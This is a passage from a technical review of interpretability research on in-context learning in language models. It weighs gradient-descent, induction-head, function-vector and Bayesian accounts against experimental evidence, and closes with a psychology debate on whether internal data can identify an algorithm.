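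Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) point out in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* that the gradients in the two claims have little in common. A linear regression's gradient is a short formula that one attention layer can compute, while a language model's gradient with respect to its own weights depends on every layer. Evidence for the inner-model claim therefore does not support the fine-tuning claim.

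### Attention rewritten as a weight change

The fine-tuning claim comes from *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022), which starts from the same kind of algebra as the one-layer construction. Training a linear layer on some examples changes its output by the same amount as adding linear attention over those examples, where the keys are the examples' inputs and the values are the error signals (the corrections to the outputs, scaled by the learning rate).

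Dai and colleagues ran the algebra in reverse. If one drops the softmax, an attention head's output for a query q is

(W + Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ) q

where W is what the head would apply without any examples, and kᵢ and vᵢ are the keys and values of the example tokens. The examples therefore act like a change to W. Dai and colleagues call the values "meta-gradients".

However, the algebra doesn't require the values to behave like gradients. Fine-tuning gets its error signals by comparing the model's predictions with the right answers, whereas in attention the value weights produce the values, and the formula holds even when those weights are random. The fine-tuning claim therefore depends on experiments.

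### How similar the two looked

Dai and colleagues tested two GPT-style models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six classification datasets. They gave each model up to 32 examples in its prompt, then separately fine-tuned it on the same examples. To keep the comparison close, they fine-tuned only the key and value weights and took one step per example, in the same order as the prompt. They compared what happened inside the model in the two cases.

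| What they compared | 1.3B model | 2.7B model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in attention outputs (cosine similarity) | 0.186 | 0.225 | About 0 for random changes |
| Attention to the tokens of the query (cosine similarity) | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before fine-tuning |
| Ranking of the example tokens by attention (Kendall correlation) | 0.193 | 0.214 | About 0 for random attention |

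They also looked at questions that the model got wrong without examples and right after fine-tuning. When given examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning, the smaller model answered 86% of these correctly and the larger one 89%. But a method that is usually right will agree with most of another method's right answers. On SST2, a set of film reviews, for example, the smaller model scored 91.8% on this measure, close to its 92.7% accuracy on the whole dataset.

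The accuracy figures also count against a close match. Examples in the prompt raised the smaller model's accuracy on SST2 from 70.5% to 92.7%, whereas fine-tuning on the same examples raised it only to 73.9%. (The researchers had picked the examples that worked best in the prompt, which explains some of the gap.)

### Noise and untrained networks

Deutch and colleagues repeated the comparison with the 1.3-billion-parameter model and found a flaw in the measure for attention outputs. Dai and colleagues had scaled every output to length 1 before calculating how much it changed, which makes unrelated changes look similar.

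Let z be a layer's output without examples, with length 1. Suppose the prompt adds random noise r to it and fine-tuning adds unrelated noise r′, each of length √3. Random vectors with many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so by Pythagoras's theorem z + r and z + r′ both have length √(1 + 3) = 2. After scaling, the two changes are

(z + r)/2 − z = (r − z)/2 and (z + r′)/2 − z = (r′ − z)/2

Both changes now contain −z/2, although r and r′ are orthogonal. The vectors r − z and r′ − z each have length 2, and their dot product is 1, so their cosine similarity is 1/(2 × 2) = 1/4. Without the scaling, the changes are r and r′, and their similarity is 0.

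This length of noise makes the arithmetic easy, but other lengths give different scores, such as about 0.15 for noise as long as z itself. Still, both averages Dai and colleagues reported are below 1/4. When Deutch and colleagues removed the scaling, their average fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

They also replaced the random baseline with untrained networks, which cannot learn from their prompts. They changed the measure for attention weights to compare changes in the weights instead of the weights themselves, most of which stay the same.

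| Dataset | Attention outputs: trained | Attention outputs: untrained | Attention weights: trained | Attention weights: untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| SST5 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| MR | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Subj | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| CB | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The trained model's attention outputs scored no better on average than the untrained model's. A network with trained embeddings and normalisation layers but otherwise random weights outscored the trained model on four of the five datasets. The similarity in attention outputs is therefore not evidence that the model learned to imitate fine-tuning.

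The results for attention weights are less clear. The trained model scored well above the untrained one on SST5 and Subj, so Deutch and colleagues overstate their result when they say that untrained models generally score at least as well. The measures also assume that every layer imitates its own fine-tuning, so they could miss a looser correspondence.

### Layer causality

Deutch and colleagues also gave a structural reason to doubt the fine-tuning claim. When a model reads a prompt, the fifth layer can use only what the first four have computed, a restriction they call "layer causality". Ordinary fine-tuning violates it because the update to the fifth layer depends on the error at the end of the network, and therefore on every later layer.

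They designed a version of gradient descent in which no information flows back from later layers. It turns each layer's output directly into a prediction of the next token, as if the network ended there, and uses the error in that prediction to update only that layer.

This raised the average similarity in attention outputs from 0.102 to 0.167, and similarity improved on five of the six datasets. For changes in attention weights, the average rose from 0.267 to 0.336. But a cosine similarity of 0.167 still means an angle of about 80° between the two changes. Deutch and colleagues could not rule out mundane causes for the improvement, such as their procedure's larger updates. Their comparison with untrained networks used ordinary gradient descent, so it is unclear how an untrained network would score with the new procedure.

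### The argument from order

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argued against any exact equivalence, for the whole model or for an inner one. Their argument has three premises:

1. If in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent, a model with examples in its prompt gives the same output as a model trained on those examples, for every query. Reordering the examples must then affect both outputs equally.
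2. Gradient descent averages the slope of the error over all the examples before it changes any weights, so their order makes no difference.
3. The order of the examples in a prompt does change a language model's output.

It follows that in-context learning is not gradient descent of this kind. The third premise is secure because each example in a prompt can draw only on the ones before it, and other researchers had already found that the order of examples has large effects. Shen and colleagues confirmed the effect of order in LLaMA-7B, a 2023 language model, by giving it the same eight examples in ten different orders.

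The second premise is true only if each step uses all the examples together. Deutch and colleagues object that Dai and colleagues fine-tuned on one example at a time, which makes the order matter. Shen and colleagues partly anticipated this objection by testing SGD and Adam, two common variants of gradient descent that are sensitive to order, and found that in-context learning was still much more sensitive than either. This is evidence against those variants as Shen and colleagues ran them, but the difference is one of degree, and how much order matters in training depends on choices such as the learning rate.

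The argument rules out the inner-model claim only for exact gradient descent on all the examples at once. It does not rule out the construction by Akyürek and colleagues, which updates the inner model one example at a time. It also does not rule out approximate gradient descent, because the first premise requires identical outputs for every query. For example, a language model could take roughly correct steps on an inner model while giving too much weight to the latest examples.

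### Comparisons on LLaMA-7B

Shen and colleagues also compared the outputs of the two kinds of learning directly. They gave LLaMA-7B between one and eight examples from each of four datasets, either in the prompt or as training data. They fine-tuned either the whole model or only the value weights of one middle or late layer, where earlier work suggested an inner model might be. They measured accuracy and how much the two kinds of learning agreed on the ten most probable next tokens.

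In-context learning and fine-tuning differed clearly on every measure. Switching from in-context learning to fine-tuning changed the most probable tokens more than reordering the examples in a prompt did. Fine-tuning also needed far more data to reach similar accuracy. On AGNews, a set of news articles to sort by topic, its accuracy was 42% with 8 examples and 69% with 512. Shen and colleagues describe the 69% as comparable to in-context learning with only a few examples.

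These results show that the two procedures behave differently in practice, but they are weaker evidence about mechanism. Shen and colleagues trained for up to 200 passes over a handful of examples, which risks overfitting, whereas Dai and colleagues used a single pass. Fine-tuned models also agreed poorly with each other when their learning rate and amount of training differed, so their low agreement with in-context learning is weaker evidence of a difference than it seems. Shen and colleagues also acknowledge that they could test only a few of the places where an inner model might be.

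A later comparison also shows how much the results depend on the set-up. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) taught 18 models artificial languages with known grammars, and fine-tuning usually worked better than examples in the prompt. They also measured whether the same strings were easy or hard to predict under both methods. The correlation was positive but tended to fall as the number of examples grew. If in-context learning imitated fine-tuning, we would expect the similarity to last as the models learned more. The early similarity may just reflect the pretrained model that both methods start from.

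### Whether the weights look right

Shen and colleagues also object that the weight matrices in the one-layer construction are mostly zeros, while LLaMA's have far fewer entries close to zero. If the inputs and outputs each have 4,096 numbers, as LLaMA-7B's embeddings do, the construction's key and query matrices have 8,192 rows and columns but only 4,096 nonzero entries, so more than 99.99% of their entries are zeros. About 75% of the value matrix's entries are zeros.

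This rules out a literal copy of the construction, which nobody should expect to find in a language model. It is weak evidence against the algorithm, because very different weights can perform the same calculation. For example, rotating the coordinates in which a network stores its vectors and adjusting the matrices to match removes the zeros without changing the output.

Shen and colleagues also observe that GPT-J's ability to learn from its prompt stayed fairly stable during a stretch of training while its weights kept changing. They conclude that no single set of weights is responsible for this ability. This is a fair objection to a proof that covers only one set of weights, but many different sets could carry out the same algorithm.

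### A weight change that always exists

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, revived the idea that a prompt changes a model's weights, without dropping the softmax. Suppose the first weight of the MLP after an attention layer is 3, and the attention layer passes it 2 when the prompt has no examples and 5 when it does. With the examples, the MLP computes 3 × 5 = 15. It would get the same result without them if the weight were 7.5, since 7.5 × 2 = 15.

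The same trick works for vectors. Let a be the attention output without the examples, δ the amount by which the examples change it, and W the MLP's first weight matrix. The smallest change to W that reproduces the effect of the examples is

ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / |a|²

Multiplying ΔW by a gives Wδ, which is exactly what the examples would have contributed. ΔW has rank 1, meaning all its rows are multiples of a single vector. In a standard transformer, the attention output also bypasses the MLP, so a bias needs correcting too.

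This identity necessarily holds for any model in which a is not zero, including models with random weights, recurrent networks, and networks that ignore the labels in their prompts. It therefore cannot be used to distinguish one algorithm from another. Dherin and colleagues say that the model never computes the weight change, and that their result is about equivalent outputs, not the steps of the calculation.

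Dherin and colleagues also show that adding the prompt's tokens one at a time produces a series of weight changes that one can write as gradient descent. This too is always possible, because one can invent a suitable loss for any change. For example, changing a weight from 3 to 7.5 is one gradient step with a learning rate of 1 on the loss −4.5w. They acknowledge this, and say the interesting part is what the gradient measures, which is how much each new token alters the attention output.

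Some of their experiments could have counted against their claim. In a transformer trained on regression, the implied weight changes pointed in much the same direction as the changes from fine-tuning the MLP on the same examples. In a recurrent network, the implied changes did not settle down as the prompt grew. But these experiments concern regression, not pretrained language models. The implied weight change also differs for every query, whereas fine-tuning produces a single change that applies to all queries.

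### Induction heads and function vectors

Other researchers have looked for the parts of a language model responsible for learning from the prompt. One candidate is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If a text mentions "Mrs Dalloway" and later "Mrs" again, the head attends to "Dalloway" and makes it more likely as the next token. An earlier head marks each token with the one before it, and the induction head then attends to the token marked with "Mrs".

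*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning. It measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In small models, this difference grew at the point in training when induction heads appeared, and removing the heads reduced it. Removing most other heads seemed to improve in-context learning by this measure, an oddity the paper discusses. This may be because removing them damaged ordinary prediction and left more for the context to contribute.

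The other candidate is the function vector, which Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) described in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. They found it as follows:

1. Run the model on many prompts that demonstrate a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and record each attention head's average output.
2. Run it on prompts with shuffled answers, which no longer demonstrate the task. Replace one head's output with its recorded average and see how much more likely the right answer becomes.
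3. Choose the heads with the largest effects across many tasks (10 of the 448 in GPT-J) and add up their average outputs for one task. The total is that task's function vector.

With no examples in the prompt, adding this vector to the model's activations raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% for Llama 2 70B. These figures count only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. It had much less effect when added in late layers, which suggests that it triggers a procedure in later layers instead of producing the answer itself.

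Both mechanisms are alternatives to the fine-tuning claim, since neither involves anything like an update to every layer's weights. Function vectors also suggest that examples often help a model identify a task it can already perform. These vectors are less clearly an alternative to the inner-model claim. A regression's weights, stored in the activations, would also be a compact summary of the task, and the experiments do not show how the heads compute the vector from the examples.

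### Removing the heads

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two candidates, induction heads and function-vector heads, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Few heads ranked in the top 2% on both scores, but function-vector heads tended to score highly as induction heads and vice versa. An experiment that removes the strongest induction heads may therefore also remove function-vector heads. To separate the effects, they removed heads of one kind while sparing the strongest heads of the other, replacing each removed head's output with its average.

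Which heads mattered more depended on how in-context learning was measured. On tasks with ten examples in the prompt, removing function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy, while removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters did about as little harm as removing random heads. The 2022 paper instead measured how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones, and by that measure induction heads mattered more in all but the smaller models. Much of the disagreement was therefore about what "in-context learning" means.

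The selection method somewhat favours function-vector heads. Researchers identify these heads by their effect on answers in tasks with examples, whereas they identify induction heads by how they attend to repeated random tokens. This makes it less surprising that function-vector heads matter more for tasks with examples, although Yin and Steinhardt used different tasks for selection and testing.

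Yin and Steinhardt also followed the heads through training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, and none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the simpler induction mechanism helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

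Work from 2026 supports the basic contrast but complicates both accounts. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same split between the two measures in three more models. The models that gained layers during training or reused their layers relied more on induction heads than an ordinary model did. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) confirmed that removing the top induction head harms copying from the prompt, but found that removing the MLP in the same layer harms it about as much or more. In the smallest Pythia model, removing the head lowered the copying score by 1.41, and removing the MLP lowered it by 2.16.

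Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, found that some candidate function-vector heads work against the right answer. Removing these "cancellers" raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in three Pythia models on two kinds of rule. In one case, removing the helpful heads lowered the right answer's log-probability advantage by 0.25, and removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Removing both had almost no effect, so a small effect from removing a whole group is poor evidence that its members do nothing.

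A function vector also needs other components to have its effect. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) studied how Gemma 2-2B completes patterns such as ABA, in which the third item repeats the first. Adding a function vector, which specifies the rule, raised accuracy on prompts without examples from 1% to 86%. When the researchers switched off nine heads that apply the rule by retrieving the answer, accuracy fell to 13%.

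### What was refuted

The argument from order refuted the claim that in-context learning is exactly equivalent to gradient descent on all the examples at once, whether on the model's own weights or on an inner model. The results from untrained networks removed the main internal evidence for the fine-tuning claim, but they did not show that trained models never approximate fine-tuning. Layer causality makes ordinary fine-tuning an unlikely description, although a version that updates each layer separately is still possible.

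The inner-model claim is largely untested in pretrained language models. Deutch and colleagues mention a construction in which a transformer trains a smaller transformer as it reads its prompt, and they know of no sign that real models do this. But the experiments against the fine-tuning claim did not search a language model's activations for an inner model's parameters.

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, corrupted the examples in prompts about factual relations, then restored only part of Llama-3-8B's activations. Restoring about 70 of the 4,096 dimensions recovered 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while restoring all the other dimensions recovered none. They had predicted this from a theory in which the model estimates a few numbers by regression. The result also fits other accounts, because a model that merely recognised a familiar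 relation could store it just as compactly.

To tell these apart, researchers would need to predict how the stored task should change with each new example, then check whether it does. Averaging over many prompts, as Todd and colleagues did, hides such changes. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) instead extracts a function vector from each prompt, which makes this kind of test more practical.

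## Whether Bayesian inference is a rival to gradient descent

Function vectors suggest that language models often identify a familiar task from a few examples. Bayesian inference is the standard mathematical treatment of this process. It starts with a probability for each hypothesis, called the prior, and revises it using evidence to get the posterior. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed that language models learn from prompts in this way in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*.

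### Inferring the task behind a prompt

The sentences of a document usually have something in common, such as all belonging to a short biography. Xie and colleagues call this a hidden "concept". A model that predicts text well has to infer the concept from the preceding text, and they argue that it infers what the examples in a prompt have in common in the same way.

One of their prompts reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". Suppose there are only two possible tasks, giving a nationality and giving an occupation, with prior probabilities of 20% and 80%. Suppose "German" has a probability of 0.9 under the first task and 0.1 under the second. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the probability of the observed word, which gives 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives 69% and 31%. If the probabilities for "Indian"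 are the same, the second example raises the probability of the nationality task to 95%.

The prediction is an average of each task's prediction, weighted by the task's posterior probability. If "Polish" also has a probability of 90% under one task and 10% under the other, its overall probability is 26% with no examples, 65% after one and 86% after two.

Prompts that list examples are unlike ordinary text, because a biography rarely jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved, for a simplified kind of text, that the predictions still become as accurate as possible as examples accumulate, provided each example carries enough information about the concept to outweigh the confusion from the jumps. The proof assumes that the model has learned the statistics of its training text perfectly, so it describes an ideal predictor and does not establish what steps a network takes.

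The experiments testing the Bayesian account used artificial text with five concepts. Transformers and LSTMs both made better predictions when the prompt had more examples or longer ones. In one comparison, the LSTM reached 96% accuracy and the best transformer 85%. LSTMs have no attention, so they cannot use the attention-based construction for gradient descent, and the Bayesian account therefore covers networks that the construction does not. Learning from the prompt failed when the training text had only one concept or when the prompt used a concept missing from training.

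### The same regression described twice

In Marr's terms, the Bayesian account could describe what a network computes, while gradient descent describes how it does so. Both accounts can be true at once, as in linear regression.

Suppose y = wx plus random noise with a variance of 1, and the prior for w is a bell curve (a Gaussian) centred on 0, also with a variance of 1. After some examples, the posterior for w is proportional to

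exp(−w²/2) × exp(−½ Σ (yᵢ − wxᵢ)²)

The most probable w minimises ½w² + ½ Σ (yᵢ − wxᵢ)², which is ridge regression with a penalty of 1. In general, the penalty is the noise variance divided by the prior variance. For the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), the weight is about 1.67, as before, and the prediction for x = 3 is 5. The posterior is also a bell curve, so its peak is its average, and 5 is the Bayesian prediction with the smallest expected squared error.

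Gradient descent can find this weight. The slope of the penalised error is 6w − 10, so steps of size 0.1 from zero give 1, 1.4, 1.56 and 1.62, approaching 1.67. Newton's method reaches it faster, and a single division gives it directly. Predictions that match ridge regression are therefore evidence that a network computes the Bayesian answer, but they don't show which of these procedures it uses.

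The two accounts are not always compatible, though. A network that took only the first of those steps would predict 3 instead of 5, and 3 is a poor approximation to the Bayesian answer.

Bayesian inference also gives the uncertainty in a weight as well as its best value. In the example, the posterior variance of w is 1/6, so the variance of the prediction is 1 + 9/6 = 2.5 at x = 3 but only 1 at x = 0. Gradient descent on one weight produces a single value with no measure of its uncertainty, so a network that did nothing else would assign the same uncertainty to both predictions.

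Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, gave Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained language model, pairs of numbers from noisy linear functions. They compared its probabilities for the next digit with the full Bayesian prediction and with a prediction that treated the least-squares weight as certain. After four examples, the model was closer to the Bayesian prediction in 95% of cases. Its average distance was 0.77 bits from the Bayesian prediction and 1.43 bits from the least-squares one. This is evidence against a bare least-squares fit, but the model matched the Bayesian prediction only loosely.

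### When the training tasks are the prior

A Bayesian account makes definite predictions only once someone specifies the prior. The obvious choice is the set of tasks in the training data, which Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*.

Most earlier experiments had used a new function for every prompt. Raventós and colleagues instead drew a fixed set of functions, each with 8 weights, from a Gaussian and trained transformers only on those. They compared the transformers' predictions with those of two Bayesian predictors: a memorising one, whose prior contains only the training functions, and ridge regression, whose prior is the full Gaussian.

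The memorising predictor and ridge regression can give very different predictions. Suppose the only training functions were y = 0 and y = 3x. On the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), their squared errors total 20 and 5. With a noise variance of 1, the memorising predictor assigns more than 99.9% probability to y = 3x and predicts about 9 for x = 3. Ridge regression predicts 5, much closer to the 6 given by y = 2x, which fits both points exactly.

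Transformers trained on up to about 64 functions behaved like the memorising predictor, doing very well on those functions and badly on new ones. As the number of training functions grew, they approached ridge regression much faster than the memorising predictor did. On functions halfway between two training functions, the transformer trained on 32 functions again matched the memorising predictor. With 1,024 training functions it beat that predictor but not ridge regression, and with 32,768 it did as well as ridge regression.

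The effect of further training is harder to explain. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 functions, more training on the same functions pushed the network towards memorising them, as one would expect, since memorising always gives the lowest possible training loss. Above the threshold, more training made the predictions more like ridge regression, even though memorising would have given a lower loss.

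Raventós and colleagues conclude that Bayesian inference over the training tasks cannot fully explain in-context learning. This is right, but the "non-Bayesian" in their title is misleading without the qualification "over the training tasks", because ridge regression is the Bayesian answer under a broader prior. However, a Bayesian account explains little if its prior is chosen after seeing the results.

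The networks trained on few functions are also a problem for the gradient-descent account. Gradient descent on a weight works equally well on familiar and unfamiliar functions, but these networks failed on unfamiliar ones, so training on regression does not always produce a regression algorithm.

Raventós and colleagues measured the loss along a straight line between the weights of two networks, much as von Oswald and colleagues had averaged weights. Networks trained on many functions lay in the same low-loss region as one trained on unlimited functions. A large loss barrier separated that network from those trained on fewer than 8,192 functions. This suggests that the two groups of networks found different solutions, but it doesn't identify either one, and Raventós and colleagues did not study mechanism.

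### The martingale test

Another test needs no assumption about which tasks are in the prior. If the order of the observations does not matter, a Bayesian predictor's predictions do not change, on average, when it is given data it generated itself. Such predictions form a martingale, a quantity whose expected future value equals its present value.

A predictor that estimates the chance of heads as (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2) gives 2/3 after one toss that lands heads. If the next toss is sampled from the predictor's own estimate, it lands heads with probability 2/3, which would raise the estimate to 3/4, and tails with probability 1/3, which would lower it to 1/2. The average is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, so the estimate does not change on average.

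*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) applied this test to language models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each model was given 50 tosses of a biased coin and continued the sequence many times. For continuations of 25 tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, with GPT-4 the main exception. Deviations were more common for continuations of 100 tosses. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 deviated clearly within 50 numbers, and GPT-3.5 deviated in other versions of the task. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a version written as text about patients' symptoms and diseases.

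Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. The long continuations are their weakest evidence because, as they acknowledge, errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of an error at each step has a 22% chance of at least one error in 25 steps and a 63% chance in 100. The short continuations of numbers drawn from a bell curve are better evidence.

The claim that the test refutes also differs from the one Xie and colleagues made. The test assumes a predictor whose predictions do not depend on the order of the data. Order matters in ordinary text, and in the theory of Xie and colleagues the examples in a prompt are not independent under the model's training distribution. A Bayesian predictor whose prior allowed for a trend in the coin tosses could also fail the test. Falck and colleagues have therefore ruled out exact Bayesian inference of the kind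 that suits these data, but not every Bayesian account of a language model. The models' sensitivity to order is equally strong evidence against gradient descent on all the examples at once, so it does not favour either account.

Chlon and colleagues accept that the equivalence is not exact and measure how large the gap is. After 256 coin tosses, Qwen2.5-7B's predictions were only about 0.02 bits per toss worse than the Bayesian ones. But after that many tosses, the observed frequency gives nearly the same prediction as Bayesian inference. Short sequences distinguish the two better. After four symbols from an alphabet of four, the model's predictions, averaged over different orders, were 0.76 bits closer to the Bayesian ones than to the observed frequencies.

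That advantage almost vanished when the researchers added one to each count before calculating the frequencies. They point out that this is expected, because adding one to each count is itself Bayesian inference with a flat prior. A network could therefore make Bayesian predictions by counting, with no list of hypotheses inside it. Chlon and colleagues did find that the model uses counts, but a network that used plain frequencies would need them too. Copying a small part of the model's activations from one prompt into another with different counts recovered 88% of the difference in the logits, while copying random parts recovered nothing.

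*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to a more ordinary task, in which Llama-3.1-8B answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly. The model's average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Kim, Lee and colleagues note that settling is necessary for the martingale property but does not prove it. Even a full pass would be little evidence of which procedure the model uses, because a program that repeated a randomly chosen earlier answer would also pass.

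### A shifting mixture of two predictors

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, reject the choice between one prior and the other. They model a transformer's output as a weighted average of the memorising predictor and a generalising one, such as ridge regression. Training shifts the weights. The log-odds of memorising over generalising are

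γN^(1−α) ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

where N is the amount of training and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks. K_M and K_G measure the complexity of the two predictors, estimated by compressing a program for each, along with any data it needs, and taking the file size. The researchers fitted α, β and γ to the transformers' predictions.

Early in training the second term dominates, which favours the simpler, generalising predictor. The first term grows with N and can eventually exceed the second. The formula explains why some transformers generalise at first and later switch to memorising. With more training tasks, the memorising predictor needs a longer program, so the switch comes later.

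The formula fits the transformers' predictions very well. Wurgaft and colleagues tested it under 72 sets of conditions across regression, classification and a task about drawing balls from urns, with 11 training runs in each set. In regression, it explained an average of 97% of the variation in the predictions. Its weakest part is the measure of complexity. In three classification conditions, this measure failed to reflect how readily transformers memorise a few items, so the researchers compensated by multiplying the generalising program's size by five.

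Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute the threshold that Raventós and colleagues reported. They found that even transformers that generalised throughout training kept getting closer to both the generalising and the memorising predictor, and closed the gap to the memorising one faster. They suspect that all such networks would eventually memorise. Their examples have 256 and 512 training functions, far fewer than the threshold Raventós and colleagues found in a different set-up, so this remains a conjecture for very diverse training data.

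All of this evidence comes from outputs. An output that is a mix of 70% one predictor and 30% the other could come from two circuits whose contributions add up, or from one circuit that computes something in between.

### Circuits for memorising and generalising

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences of 10 symbols produced by Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. They trained each network on a fixed number of chains. To find the circuits the networks used, they cut connections between components one at a time and measured how much the predictions changed.

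The networks that generalised best used an induction head. Here the head averages over every earlier match, which gives the observed frequencies without storing particular chains.

The networks that memorised used a different circuit, which the researchers call a task recognition head:

1. The first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring symbols.
2. The second attention layer averages these codes over the whole sequence, producing a "task vector".
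3. The last MLP combines the task vector with the current symbol and outputs the probabilities for the chain it has recognised.

This layout suits Bayes' rule because the probability of a sequence under a given chain is a product with one factor for each pair of neighbours. Its logarithm is therefore a sum over pairs, so the average over pairs and the length of the sequence are enough to calculate the posterior for every chain.

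When Gibson and colleagues copied the task vector from a sequence produced by one chain into a run on another chain's sequence, the network predicted according to the first chain. Linear probes suggested that the vector encodes the posterior over chains rather than the frequencies of pairs. This evidence is much more specific than a match in outputs, because the posterior is the intermediate quantity that someone testing the Bayesian account would look for. The swap shows that the vector controls which chain the network uses, but it does not test each probability in the posterior separately.

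The internal evidence also separated two thresholds. Below one of them, at about 94 chains, networks went straight to memorising. Gibson and colleagues attribute this to a race between circuits. Making one part of the induction head learn more slowly roughly doubled this threshold, and giving the network the identity of each chain, which speeds up memorising, raised it about tenfold. The first result is hard to explain by loss and complexity alone, since the slowdown changed neither the data nor the architecture. Wurgaft and colleagues could account for it only by letting their fitted values change.

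With between about 94 and 7,000 chains, networks generalised first and memorised later. With more chains than that, Gibson and colleagues expect networks never to memorise, because the last MLP cannot retrieve so many chains. They extrapolated the 7,000 from how long the switch to memorising took with fewer chains. If this estimate is right, the conjecture that all networks eventually memorise is false for this task.

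They also found that a network can generalise without an induction head. A simplified network with only a task recognition head could generalise almost perfectly if it saw enough chains and its task vector had room for about 100 numbers, one for each possible pair of symbols. Two different mechanisms can therefore produce the same Bayesian predictions, so fitting a model to those predictions cannot show which mechanism produced them.

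### Which disagreements are about levels

For transformers trained on a wide range of regression functions, Bayesian inference can describe the predictions while gradient descent is a possible method of computing them, so the two are compatible. The predictions are close to those of ridge regression, which is Bayesian under a Gaussian prior. The open question about mechanism is which iterative method the transformers use to compute them. The dispute over whether to call these networks Bayesian is mostly about the choice of prior.

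The other disagreements are factual. The networks that Raventós and colleagues tested after training on a few dozen functions did not handle new ones. Language models are sensitive to the order of examples, which rules out the exact versions of both the Bayesian and gradient-descent accounts. It is still unknown whether very diverse training permanently prevents memorising.

The mechanism in pretrained language models is also an open question. Gibson and colleagues note that nobody has yet traced a circuit in these models that recognises tasks the way theirs does. Finding one would support the Bayesian account as a description of the steps the models carry out, and would make it a real rival to the claim that they fit a small inner model by gradient descent.

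## Whether internal evidence can single out one algorithm

Researchers look inside networks because different procedures can produce the same outputs. But different accounts might also fit the same internal measurements, in which case looking inside would not identify the procedure either. Psychologists, who had much less data, argued about a similar difficulty in the 1970s.

### The dispute about mental images

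The psychologists disagreed about what people store when they picture something. One camp thought that mental images were laid out in space, like pictures. The other thought that people stored propositions, abstract statements that can be true or false, such as "the lamp is left of the sofa". Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour could not settle the question. A representation affects behaviour only through the processes that use it, so a theorist can swap one representation for another and still predict the same behaviour by adjusting the processes.

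Suppose people take longer to shift their attention between two objects in an imagined room when the objects are further apart. At least two processes could produce this delay: people might scan across a mental picture, or they might store only propositions that link each object to its nearest neighbour and work along the chain.

Anderson had earlier favored propositional representations, but he defended a deliberately crude picture theory to show how hard it was to refute. Critics had objected that people can call up an image directly from a description such as "my living room", whereas someone with a pile of raw pictures would have to search through it. Anderson answered by attaching verbal labels to the pictures. He thought parsimony and efficiency might help show whether the mind has separate codes for visual and verbal information, but he concluded that nobody could establish whether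 a representation was pictorial or propositional without "decisive physiological data".

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's theorem did not support his conclusions. Two of the objections also apply to neural networks. The first is that Anderson assumed one could translate each state of one theory into a state of its rival and back, which may not be possible. For example, a picture of a room fixes the distance between every pair of objects, while a list of statements may leave some distances out. The second is that a theory does not deserve as much credence as its rival just because someone can make it fit the data that supported the rival.

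Brain imaging later supplied physiological data, but Coltheart (2006), in *What has functional neuroimaging told us about the mind (so far)?*, concluded that no imaging study had yet distinguished between competing psychological theories. Henson (2006), in *What has (neuro)psychology told us about the mind (so far)?*, disagreed, mainly because he thought he and Coltheart meant different things by "distinguish". One of Coltheart's examples was the dispute over whether readers convert print to speech all at once or partly from left to right. For the second theory, Coltheart cited behavioural evidence that the effect of an irregular spelling on reading time depends on where it occurs in the word.

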